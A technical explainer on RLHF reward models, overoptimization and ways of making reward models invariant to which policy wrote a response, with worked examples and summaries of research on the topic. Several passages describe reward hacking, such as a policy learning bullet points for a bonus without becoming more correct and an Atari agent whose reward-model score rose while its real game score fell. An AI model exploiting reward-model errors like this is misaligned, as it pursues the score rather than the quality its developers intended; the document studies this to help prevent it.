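# Invariance of reward models across the policies that generate responses

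## Reward models, the policies behind their data, and overoptimization

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. These scores cost far less than collecting a human opinion on every response. Researchers call the language model that writes the responses, together with its sampling settings, a policy.

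A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of responses from one or more policies, but reinforcement learning then produces a policy that writes differently from all of them. One proposed remedy is invariance across policies, which means training the reward model to behave the same way whichever policy wrote the response.

### From a preference pair to a score

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure, which starts with a language model trained by supervised fine-tuning on example prompts with good answers. For each prompt $x$, the procedure samples two responses from this model, and an annotator, either a person or another language model, picks the better one. The prompt, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$ form one preference pair in the dataset.

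To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has some hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

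Equal rewards make a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of the pairwise loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Confident mistakes therefore move the parameters most, while pairs that the model already confidently orders correctly hardly move them. The model can lower the loss by scoring responses on any property of the text that separates winners from losers, whether that is sound reasoning or bullet points.

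The reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The layer converts the network's internal representation of the last token into the score.

Only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful here. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt, or adding any quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, leaves these differences unchanged, along with every probability and loss. A score of 7.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the labels don't determine how scores on different prompts compare.

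Suppose annotators compare policy A's responses only with each other, and policy B's only with each other, and the two policies never write the same text. Adding a constant to all of B's scores would then leave the loss unchanged. The labels determine only the order within each policy, so the gap between the two policies' scores depends on how the network generalizes from one set of texts to the other.

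### Where the responses come from

The simplest source of responses is a single fine-tuned model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from one 4-billion-parameter model and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons.

Other developers collect data in rounds, from successive checkpoints. Anthropic's researchers, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), began with 86,000 comparisons of responses from a single 52-billion-parameter model. For the next 54,000 comparisons, the same model wrote several candidates (most often 16), and a first reward model selected among them. The last 22,000 came from a series of RLHF-trained models, which the team updated about once a week for five weeks. The second batch already came from a new policy,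 even though the model's weights had not changed, because selecting among candidates changes the distribution of responses.

Public datasets often draw on a pool of unrelated models. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses 17 models, including GPT-4, several versions of LLaMA and some much weaker systems. For each of 63,967 instructions, four models from this pool wrote responses, and GPT-4 scored the resulting 255,864 responses. A more recent pipeline, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), uses 30 open-weight models from 12 families. Another method needs no annotator. It pairs responses from a large and a small model of the same family and always labels the large model's response the winner. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 used this method, and *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026)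 studies where it fails.

Preference pairs from these sources are either within-policy, where both responses come from the same policy, or cross-policy, where they come from different ones. A single fine-tuned model produces only within-policy pairs. UltraFeedback contains only cross-policy pairs because four different models respond to each instruction. Anthropic's annotators saw both kinds.

Knowing which policy generated each response can help a great deal in predicting the label of a cross-policy pair, but not of a within-policy pair, where both responses come from the same policy. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a study of reward models for AI-generated video, reports a predictor that receives only the names of the two generators. On the human preference benchmarks in the study, it picked the preferred clip 74.1% to 78.2% of the time, which beat the study's best reward model on each benchmark.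 Some generators are better than others, so the name is evidence about quality. But a reward model that had learned only to recognize generators would score very well on such a benchmark and be of little use for choosing between two clips by the same generator.

To guard against this danger, Cui and colleagues included large and small models from the same series in their pool, so that the same writing style would appear at several levels of quality.

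### What reinforcement learning does to the distribution of responses

The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, and the original stays frozen as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At each step, the current policy $\pi$ generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), then raises the probability of responses that scored above the policy's expected score for that prompt and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

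Left to itself this process can wander a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses that $\pi$ writes, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows when $\pi$ often writes things that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would rarely write. The full objective is

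$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the policy $\pi_\star$ that maximizes it. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the score:

$$\frac{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r_\theta(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

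Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ and rearranging turns it into the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_\star$, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi_\star$ is the optimum. Real training runs push the policy toward this optimum but stop short of it.

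Reinforcement learning thus reweights the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes one response to a prompt 1% of the time and another 99% of the time, and the rare one scores 2 points higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the rare response grow by a factor of $e^4$, about 55, and it appears 36% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, the factor is $e^8$ and it appears 97% of the time. The arbitrary per-prompt constant $c(x)$ cancels out, so the policy also depends only on score differences. The policy changes by the same amount whether the 2 points reflect a better answer or an error of the reward model.

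Optimization can make routine a kind of response that the reference policy would write once in a million attempts. Such a response isn't strictly new, because a language model gives every text some probability above zero, but a dataset of 100,000 comparisons will probably contain no example of it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, described this as a large shift between what the reward model trained on and what it has to score. Its remedy was to keep collecting labels on the current policy's responses during training, which mattered for summarization but made little difference on simpler style tasks.

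### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Observing it requires measuring true quality throughout the run, which would take a great many human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used the score of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher score as the winner. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. The proxies approximated the gold model from its choices alone, as ordinary reward models approximate human judgment. The researchers then optimized policies against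 a proxy and tracked the gold score as optimization proceeded.

They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy's favourite is the output; this moves the policy a KL distance of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from where it started, about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$. In both cases the proxy score went on climbing while the gold score rose, reached a peak and came down. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

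$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the optimized policy does no better than the initial one. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The best-of-$n$ form was chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its prediction held up when tested at $n = 60{,}000$.

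Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so it worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. If the result holds generally, the penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a bad reward model but does not improve the reward model.

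Aouad and colleagues have since repeated the design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the highest peak attainable with $M$ comparisons grows in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%, so adding more data of the same kind raises the peak very slowly.

In both experiments, the gold reward model is a neural network with its own quirks, so a higher gold score doesn't guarantee that people would be happier with the responses. Every comparison also came from a single policy. The curves therefore measure the damage from optimization only in that setting, and they don't show whether comparisons from several policies would reduce it.

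### Covariate shift, label shift and the question of invariance

One form of the gap between training data and deployment is covariate shift, in which the mix of responses changes but the preference between any given pair stays the same. Suppose a reward model was trained on summaries in short, plain paragraphs, and reinforcement learning moves the policy toward long, bulleted ones. Readers would still choose as before between any two particular summaries, but the policy now writes summaries of a kind the training data barely covered. Ackermann and colleagues explain overoptimization as covariate shift acting on a reward model that cannot match human preferences exactly.

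Under label shift, the proportion of good responses changes. For example, two policies might answer arithmetic problems in the same format, one correctly 40% of the time and the other 80%, with their correct answers looking alike and their wrong answers looking alike. Within-policy pairs hide this difference, because exactly half of the responses in them win however strong the policy is. The difference appears in cross-policy pairs, where the stronger policy wins more often. When reinforcement learning works, it causes both shifts at once, because it changes how the policy writes and makes its responses better.

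Treating a policy as an environment means dividing the preference data by which policy, or pair of policies, wrote the responses, and requiring some property of the reward model to stay the same in every part. This property might be its internal features, its final scoring layer or its loss, and developers would enforce the requirement with a penalty during training. The requirement might protect against overoptimization by stopping the reward model from rewarding habits of particular policies that happened to coincide with preferred responses, or it might penalize the reward model for correctly giving higher scores to policies that write better responses.

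## Four things that invariance across policies can require

Requiring a reward model to be "invariant across policies" can mean at least four things. The requirement can apply to the model's internal features, its final scoring layer, the loss, or the score of a response after a change of style. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can satisfy some of these requirements and violate others.

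### Environments made of pairs

Most methods for learning from several environments assume that each training example belongs to exactly one of them. A preference pair may not, because its two responses can come from different policies. With two policies, A and B, there are three kinds of pair: A–A, B–B and A–B. The number of kinds grows quickly as policies are added. The 17 models behind UltraFeedback can form 136 cross-policy combinations. If developers use all six possible pairs from the four responses to each instruction, each combination gets only about 2,800 pairs on average.

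Requirements on features or scores concern single responses, so checking them requires knowing only which policy wrote each response. Requirements on the loss or the scoring layer also need labels, which belong to pairs of responses. These pairs should include A–B pairs, which have one response from each policy, because a constant bonus for everything one policy writes affects the loss only in those pairs.

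Consider two policies that answer factual questions. A is correct 80% of the time and uses bullet points in 90% of its responses. B is correct 40% of the time and uses bullet points in 10% of its responses. Within each policy, bullet use is independent of correctness. Annotators always prefer a correct response to a wrong one, and the developers drop pairs in which both responses are correct or both are wrong.

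In A–B pairs, A alone is correct with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and B alone with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A's response is therefore the correct one in 0.48/0.56 = 85.7% of the pairs with exactly one correct response. A rule that picks the response with bullets, and guesses when both or neither have them, picks A's response 90% of the time. It therefore matches the label in 0.857 × 0.9 + 0.143 × 0.1 = 78.6% of these pairs. In within-policy pairs, the same rule does no better than chance.

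| Pairs | Share of ties before dropping | Bullets predict the label | Correctness predicts the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–A | 68% | 50% | 100% |
| B–B | 52% | 50% | 100% |
| A–B | 44% | 78.6% | 100% |

If A's response won every time, the bullet rule would be right in 90% of A–B pairs. Curci and colleagues show that in datasets of this kind, a style feature predicts the label better when the two generators differ more in how often they use it.

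The correctness reward gives 1 point to a correct response and 0 to a wrong one, so it averages 0.8 over A's responses and 0.4 over B's. The bullet reward gives points only for bullets. Bullets help real networks predict the A–B labels because these networks make errors when they estimate correctness. Bullets would not help a network that could detect correctness perfectly, even under pooled training.

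### Indistinguishable representations

Let $\varphi(x, y)$ be the reward model's internal representation of a response, from which the final layer computes the score. The first requirement is that this representation should not reveal who wrote the response:

$$P(\varphi \mid \text{A}) = P(\varphi \mid \text{B})$$

Developers can pursue this by adding a penalty $\lambda D$ to the pairwise loss, where $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are and $\lambda$ sets the strength. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to guess the author from $\varphi$, while the reward model learns features that make the guess fail. Two other versions look for the test function $f$ whose average differs most between the policies:

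$$D = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{A}}[f(\varphi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{B}}[f(\varphi)]$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains all functions with slope at most 1, $D$ is the Wasserstein distance. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses this distance to transfer a reward model from one language to another. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains functions of limited size built from a kernel, a measure of how similar two points are, $D$ is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses into bins by an irrelevant property, such as length, and adds the squared MMD, summed over all pairs of bins, to the Bradley–Terry loss. Treating each policy as a bin gives a penalty that encourages invariance across policies.

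The correctness reward violates this requirement. If $\varphi$ has the same distribution under both policies, so does the score, and its averages can't be 0.8 and 0.4. The bullet reward violates it too, because its averages are in the ratio 9 to 1. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in ordinary classification. In its example, half the labels are positive in one environment and nine-tenths in the other. Matching the distribution of the features across the two environments forces the classifier to predict "positive" equally often in both, so it must make some errors in at least one of them.

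If a weak version of the penalty compares only average scores, deducting points for bullets can bring it to zero. When responses with bullets lose half a point from the correctness reward, A's average becomes 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, and B's becomes 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. The reward still orders every training pair correctly, because the worst correct response scores 0.5 and the best wrong one scores 0. But reinforcement learning on this reward would push the policy to strip bullets from correct answers needlessly. A stricter distance, such as MMD with a Gaussian kernel, would still be above zero, because the two sets of scores have the same average but different spreads.

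The outcome also depends on which responses the penalty compares. After ties are removed, exactly half the responses in the within-policy pairs are correct, so the correctness reward passes on those pairs. In the remaining A–B pairs, 85.7% of A's responses and 14.3% of B's are correct, so the gap looks much larger than it is. A developer who computes the penalty on whatever preference data are available may therefore enforce something quite different from what the formula seems to require.

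When the penalty acts on scores and the policies answered different prompts, a gap in average scores may come only from the arbitrary per-prompt constants $c(x)$. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* when they tried to equalize average rewards between prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. They solved it by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt. For policies, it is enough to have A and B answer the same prompts, since the constants then cancel from the difference in averages.

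A milder form matches the distributions separately among winners and among losers. Wang and colleagues test a similar variant for irrelevant properties of responses. The correctness reward passes because every winner is correct and every loser is wrong, whichever policy wrote them. This depends on quality having only two levels. If A's winning essays are better than B's, a reward that reflects the difference fails again. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly argue that matching a classifier's features within each class goes wrong when the mix of examples inside a class changes between environments.

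### Same optimal head

The second requirement is that the features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, though their distributions may differ. It comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, who call the method invariant risk minimization. Their motivating example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. If 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand in green pasture, and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable, so the classifier should ignore it. This instability can't be detected if the two sets are pooled.

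Let $h$ be the head, the layer that turns $\varphi$ into a score, and let $L_e$ be the average pairwise loss in environment $e$. The requirement is that one head should be the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\varphi,\, h} \sum_e L_e(h \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h \in \arg\min_{\bar h} L_e(\bar h \circ \varphi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

For preference pairs, this means the chance that one response beats another, given the features of both, should be the same whether A wrote both, B wrote both, or each wrote one.

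Solving this directly is hard, because checking each constraint means training a separate head for each environment. The practical version folds the whole reward model into $\varphi$ and replaces the head with a dummy scale $w$, fixed at 1. It then asks whether any environment would benefit from a different scale. With $m$ for the margin of a pair, meaning the winner's score minus the loser's, the loss in environment $e$ as a function of $w$ is

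$$L_e(w) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[-\log \sigma(w m)\big] = \mathbb{E}_e\big[\log(1 + e^{-wm})\big]$$

Differentiating with respect to $w$ gives

$$\frac{dL_e}{dw} = -\,\mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\frac{m\, e^{-wm}}{1 + e^{-wm}}\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[m\,\sigma(-wm)\big]$$

At $w = 1$ the gradient is $-\mathbb{E}_e[m\,\sigma(-m)]$, and the training objective becomes

$$\sum_e \Big( L_e(1) + \lambda \,\big(\mathbb{E}_e[m\,\sigma(-m)]\big)^2 \Big)$$

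Increasing the scale lowers the loss on pairs that the reward model orders correctly, where $m$ is positive, and raises it on pairs that it orders wrongly, where $m$ is negative. Suppose every margin in an environment is 2 or −2. A correct pair contributes 2 × 0.119 = 0.24 to the mean, and a wrong pair contributes −2 × 0.881 = −1.76. These contributions cancel when the model orders 88% of pairs correctly, which is the win rate that Bradley–Terry predicts for a gap of 2. If the model orders only 70% correctly, the mean is −0.36, and the loss in that environment would fall if all scores shrank to about 42% of their size.

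The same calculation works for any mix of margins. Take the two responses of a pair in arbitrary order, and write $d$ for the score gap and $p$ for the true chance that the first one wins. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_e[m\,\sigma(-m)] = \mathbb{E}_e\big[d\,(p - \sigma(d))\big]$$

So the gradient is zero when predicted and actual win rates agree on average, with larger margins weighted more heavily. In this sense the margins are correctly scaled for that environment. Because the loss is convex in $w$, a zero gradient means no other scale would give a lower loss there, as Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*.

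This check is fairly weak because overconfidence on some pairs can cancel underconfidence on others. A reward model that gives every response the same score has zero margins and therefore zero penalty, so only the ordinary loss discourages that solution. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines how far the practical version can fall short of the invariance that the original definition was meant to capture. Squaring the average from one small batch also counts sampling noise as a violation. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the gradients from two independent batches of the same environment. With a few thousand pairs per combination of policies, this precaution seems worthwhile.

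In the example, the bullet reward fails. Bullets don't predict the label in A–A and B–B pairs, so the best scale for the bullet reward in those pairs is zero. In A–B pairs where only one response has bullets, the bulleted response wins 85% of the time, so the best bonus for bullets is about 1.7 points.

The correctness reward passes, although no finite scale is best in any environment, because the labels in the example are always correct and larger margins therefore always lower the loss. If annotators instead mislabeled one pair in ten, the best margin between a correct answer and a wrong one would be $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ points in all three environments. This check doesn't depend on the two policies' average scores, so A can still score twice as high as B.

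Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a similar misleading cue. The classifier had to tell low digits from high ones, and a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. The digits were coloured so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test. Pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data but 17.1% on the test data. Invariant risk minimization was less accurate on the training data, at 70.8%, but reached 66.9% on the test data. A developer who compared the two models on held-out data from the training environments would have chosen the pooled model, despite its much lower test accuracy.

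*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) is the nearest precedent for rewards, and it comes from robotics. It learns rewards from expert behaviour instead of preference labels, and treats each expert's demonstrations as an environment. In the simplest case, its gradient penalty is the squared difference between the average features of an expert's behaviour and the average that the learned reward predicts, so it too compares observation with prediction. The researchers trained new policies on the learned rewards in simulated robots with altered physics, such as different body masses. The policies' true performance was generally better when the rewards had been learned with the penalty, though the best penalty strength varied from task to task. The method assumes that all the experts perform the task about equally well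 and differ only in their habits. This assumption is false for a pool of language models that runs from GPT-4 to much weaker systems.

### Equal loss

The third requirement is that the reward model should predict labels equally well in every environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a penalty on the variance of the losses:

$$\sum_e L_e + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(L_1, \dots, L_k\big)$$

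A model that relies on a shortcut feature predicts well where the shortcut works and badly where it doesn't, so its loss varies across environments. The bullet reward, with its bonus of 1.7 points, has a loss of 0.47 in A–B pairs and 0.75 in the other two environments, where it is worse than guessing. To reduce this variation, the model has to give up the shortcut. On the coloured digits, penalizing the variation gave 68.7% test accuracy, about the same as invariant risk minimization.

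The trouble is that losses also differ for innocent reasons. If people choose the first response with probability $p$, even a perfect reward model has an average loss on that pair of

$$-\,p \log p - (1 - p)\log(1 - p)$$

Suppose policy A writes responses of similar quality, perhaps because its sampling settings make them nearly identical, and their true rewards typically differ by 0.5. The better response then wins 62% of the time, and no reward model can bring the loss on A–A pairs below 0.66. Policy B's responses vary more in quality, with typical gaps of 3, so the better one wins 95% of the time and the lowest possible loss on B–B pairs is 0.19. The two losses can be made equal only by making predictions worse on B–B pairs, where the labels are clearer, for instance by predicting a 52% chance of winning for responses that actually win 95% of the time. The penalty therefore counts noise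 in the labels as a fault of the reward model.

The paper that introduced the penalty acknowledges that the method can't tell underfitting from inherent noise and can force equally bad predictions in every environment. In its experiments with noise that varied across environments, invariant risk minimization succeeded and the variance penalty did poorly. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) shows that the problem can arise even when every environment follows the same rule. If some inputs are noisier than others and the environments contain them in different proportions, a predictor that uses only stable features still has unequal losses across environments. The 2024 paper proposes weighting the examples before comparing the losses.

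In the example, the correctness reward meets the requirement only because ties were dropped, which left every pair with a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31. Suppose the developers had kept the ties, and annotators had chosen at random when both responses were correct or both were wrong. A reward with very large margins between correct and wrong answers would then have a loss of 0.47 in A–A pairs, 0.36 in B–B pairs and 0.30 in A–B pairs. It would violate the requirement even though nothing about the reward had got worse. Developers who want to use this penalty should probably first estimate the noise in each environment, for example by having several annotators label the same pairs.

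### Unchanged score after a change of style

The fourth requirement concerns a single response and an edited copy of it. Let $\tau(y)$ be the response $y$ rewritten in another policy's style, with the content left alone. The requirement is

$$r_\theta(x, \tau(y)) = r_\theta(x, y)$$

A natural penalty is the average squared difference between the two scores. The constant $c(x)$ cancels because both versions answer the same prompt. In pairwise comparisons, a response and its restyled copy should have even odds against each other, and swapping one for the other should not change the margin against any third response.

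This is a case of counterfactual invariance, which *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) developed to formalize stress tests that change an irrelevant detail of the input and check whether the prediction changes. The correctness reward passes, because adding or removing bullets doesn't make an answer right or wrong. The bullet reward fails, and so does the correctness reward with half a point off for bullets, even though it satisfied the demand for equal averages. The two demands are incompatible whenever one policy is simply better than the other.

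Only the style should change, because replacing A's response with the one B would have written also swaps an 80% chance of being correct for a 40% chance, and the score should change accordingly. Someone therefore has to decide which properties count as style. Demir and colleagues had an easier version of this problem, because they could swap words such as "she" and "he" with fixed rules. Even so, they labelled each of their roughly 2,500 prompt pairs according to whether the demographic detail mattered for the answer, and they stress that invariance is not always desirable. Invariance to formatting is not always desirable either, since bullets are irrelevant to whether a date is correct but may well improve a recipe.

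A developer who can make these edits can also train on them. *DynaCF* (2026) makes surface-only changes to responses during training and checks whether the reward margin changes a lot or flips sign. It uses the result to reweight the preference pairs, because a pair that is harmless at one stage of training can encourage a shortcut at another. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs labeled as ties. It takes two answers to one question, attaches them to a different question for which both are irrelevant, and trains the reward model to score them equally. A model that favors bullets then learns to reward them only when the content is relevant. This is a weaker requirement than the formula above, since bullets may still raise the score of a relevant answer.

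Wang and colleagues avoid edits because they consider it very hard to turn a response of length 100 into an equivalent one of length 50. They use the MMD penalty instead, and describe matching distributions as necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. In the example, it isn't necessary either. When equal numbers of responses from A and B are mixed, 76% of those with bullets are correct, against 44% of those without, because A writes most of the bulleted ones. Matching scores between the two groups would therefore penalize the correctness reward, even though that reward passes every style swap. The variant that treats winners and losers separately doesn't have this problem here. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* gives the general reason: the statistical pattern that a counterfactually invariant model leaves in the data depends on the data's causal structure,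 so a penalty that suits one structure may be wrong for another.

Correlations have the same weakness as measures of how strongly reward models respond to style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses responses from 24 language models to test whether a reward model gives higher scores to text to which a particular language model assigns unusually high probability, compared with the other models. This sensitivity accounts for roughly 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average, and for 4% to 16% with individual models. Some of it may reflect a preference for familiar phrasing. But text that is likely under a strong model may also be better, and the correctness reward in the example would show such a correlation without responding to style.

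## The case for invariance: what makes a response good does not depend on who wrote it

Annotators who compare two responses usually see a prompt and two texts, without the names of the policies that wrote them. A policy can therefore influence their choice only through the words it produces. Write $e$ for the policy, or pair of policies, behind a preference pair. The case for invariance starts from the premise that $e$ adds nothing for someone who already has the prompt and both texts:

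$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x, y_1, y_0, e) = P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x, y_1, y_0)$$

If a strong model and a weak one write the same sentence in reply to the same prompt, the two copies are equally good.

### From blind judgement to stable features

A reward model condenses each pair of texts into features $\varphi$, which may leave out something that readers care about. The win rate given the features alone is an average over all the texts that share them:

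$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid \varphi, e) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x, y_1, y_0)\,\big|\,\varphi, e\,\big]$$

By the premise, the probability inside the expectation doesn't depend on $e$, so the left side can differ between policies only if they produce different texts with the same features and readers prefer some of those texts to others. If the link between a feature and preference changes with the policy, then the feature is at least partly a proxy for something else.

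In the example of policies A and B, bullet points predict the label only in A–B pairs, where they are a proxy for A's higher rate of correct answers.

However, a changing link shows only that the features are incomplete, not that any one of them is a shortcut. Suppose A shows its working whenever it is correct, B never does, and readers value the working. Correctness would then seem to be worth more in A's responses than in B's. The reward model should still use correctness, but it also needs a feature for the working.

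Invariance also does not help against a bias that labellers apply to every writer. If they overrate long answers no matter who wrote them, the link between length and preference is the same across writers, and an invariant reward model will keep it.

In practice, who wrote a response can affect a reward model's judgement. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model's judgement of a pair of responses depends on having seen that pair in training. On two datasets of human preferences, they found that reward models memorize shortcuts peculiar to the dataset, including the identity of the model that wrote a response. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compares how reward models built on different language models score the same responses. They slightly favour responses from their own base model or its family, and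 those trained on preference data from the Tulu models also favour Tulu's responses. Because all the reward models scored the same texts, differences in the texts' quality can't explain this pattern of disagreement.

Reinforcement learning can amplify even a small bias of this kind because it favors whatever scores well. The bias might be harmless if the reward model only had to rank texts like those it trained on. Suppose policy B uses bullets in 10% of its responses and is correct 40% of the time. Optimizing it with $\beta = 0.5$ against a reward that gives 1.7 points for bullets and nothing for correctness multiplies the odds of bullets by $e^{3.4}$, about 30, so bullets appear in 77% of responses. The average score rises by 1.1 points, but B is still correct 40% of the time. On prompts where bullets make answers worse, quality declines.

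*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early demonstration from Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Over time, the reward model scored the agent higher while its actual game score plummeted. The researchers wrote that they would like a reward model to be accurate even in situations the agent has never visited.

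If $\varphi$ captures everything that readers care about, the win rate given $\varphi$ is the same for every policy, including the one that reinforcement learning has yet to produce. Developers can't test that future policy in advance, but they can test the policies they already have and discard features whose link to preference changes from one policy to another.

### Crome: training on the assumption

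*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* states the premise unusually explicitly. It divides the attributes of an answer into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. The researchers assume that this dependence would stay the same if the whole process were repeated "with a different labeler or answer generator", whereas correlations involving spurious attributes might change.

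Assuming that the causal relationship stays the same with a new answer generator is weaker than assuming that it stays the same with a new labeller. A new generator does not change what readers prefer, but a new labeller may want something else from an answer, which would change the causal relationship. Invariance across policies needs only the assumption about generators.

The method, Crome, builds the assumption into the training data. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the causal attributes that matter for a question and rewrites answers so that they become better or worse on one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Invariance comes mainly from the tied pairs with unrelated questions described earlier. With $\Delta$ for the gap between the two scores, a tie adds the loss

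$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which has its minimum of 0.69 at $\Delta = 0$ and reaches 1.13 at a gap of 2. The researchers keep only those synthetic pairs on which an ordinarily trained reward model is unsure or wrong.

The reward models were trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of preference pairs. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and the Bradley–Terry loss, average accuracy was 79.1% for ordinary training, 83.5% for an earlier augmentation method called RRM and 85.5% for Crome. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.1%. On the benchmark's difficult chat pairs, however, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six combinations of base model and training method. reWordBench is a more relevant test here because it applies paraphrases, irrelevant additions and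 other changes that preserve meaning. On that benchmark, a pairwise version of the same Gemma model trained with Crome did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 transformations.

The researchers also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, with GPT-4 comparing the responses that each reward model picked. At $n = 4$, Crome's pick beat the ordinary reward model's in 28.1% of comparisons and lost in 13.9%. At $n = 32$, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. The lead widened because there were fewer ties. Leaving ties aside, Crome won 67% of comparisons at both values of $n$, so the wider lead isn't evidence of growing protection against overoptimization. Besides, choosing among 32 responses moves the policy a KL distance of only 2.5, well short of the distance of about 6 that Gao and colleagues reached with 1,000 responses.

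One variant of Crome comes close to invariance across policies, although Crome has no environments and doesn't use the names of UltraFeedback's 17 models. The variant rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style, and labels the resulting pair a tie. Since the two answers in an UltraFeedback pair come from different models, this trains the reward model to score the same content equally in either model's style. The variant had the best reWordBench results of all those tested. However, the researchers concede that the match in content is imperfect, and Gemini probably leaves traces of its own style in everything it rewrites.

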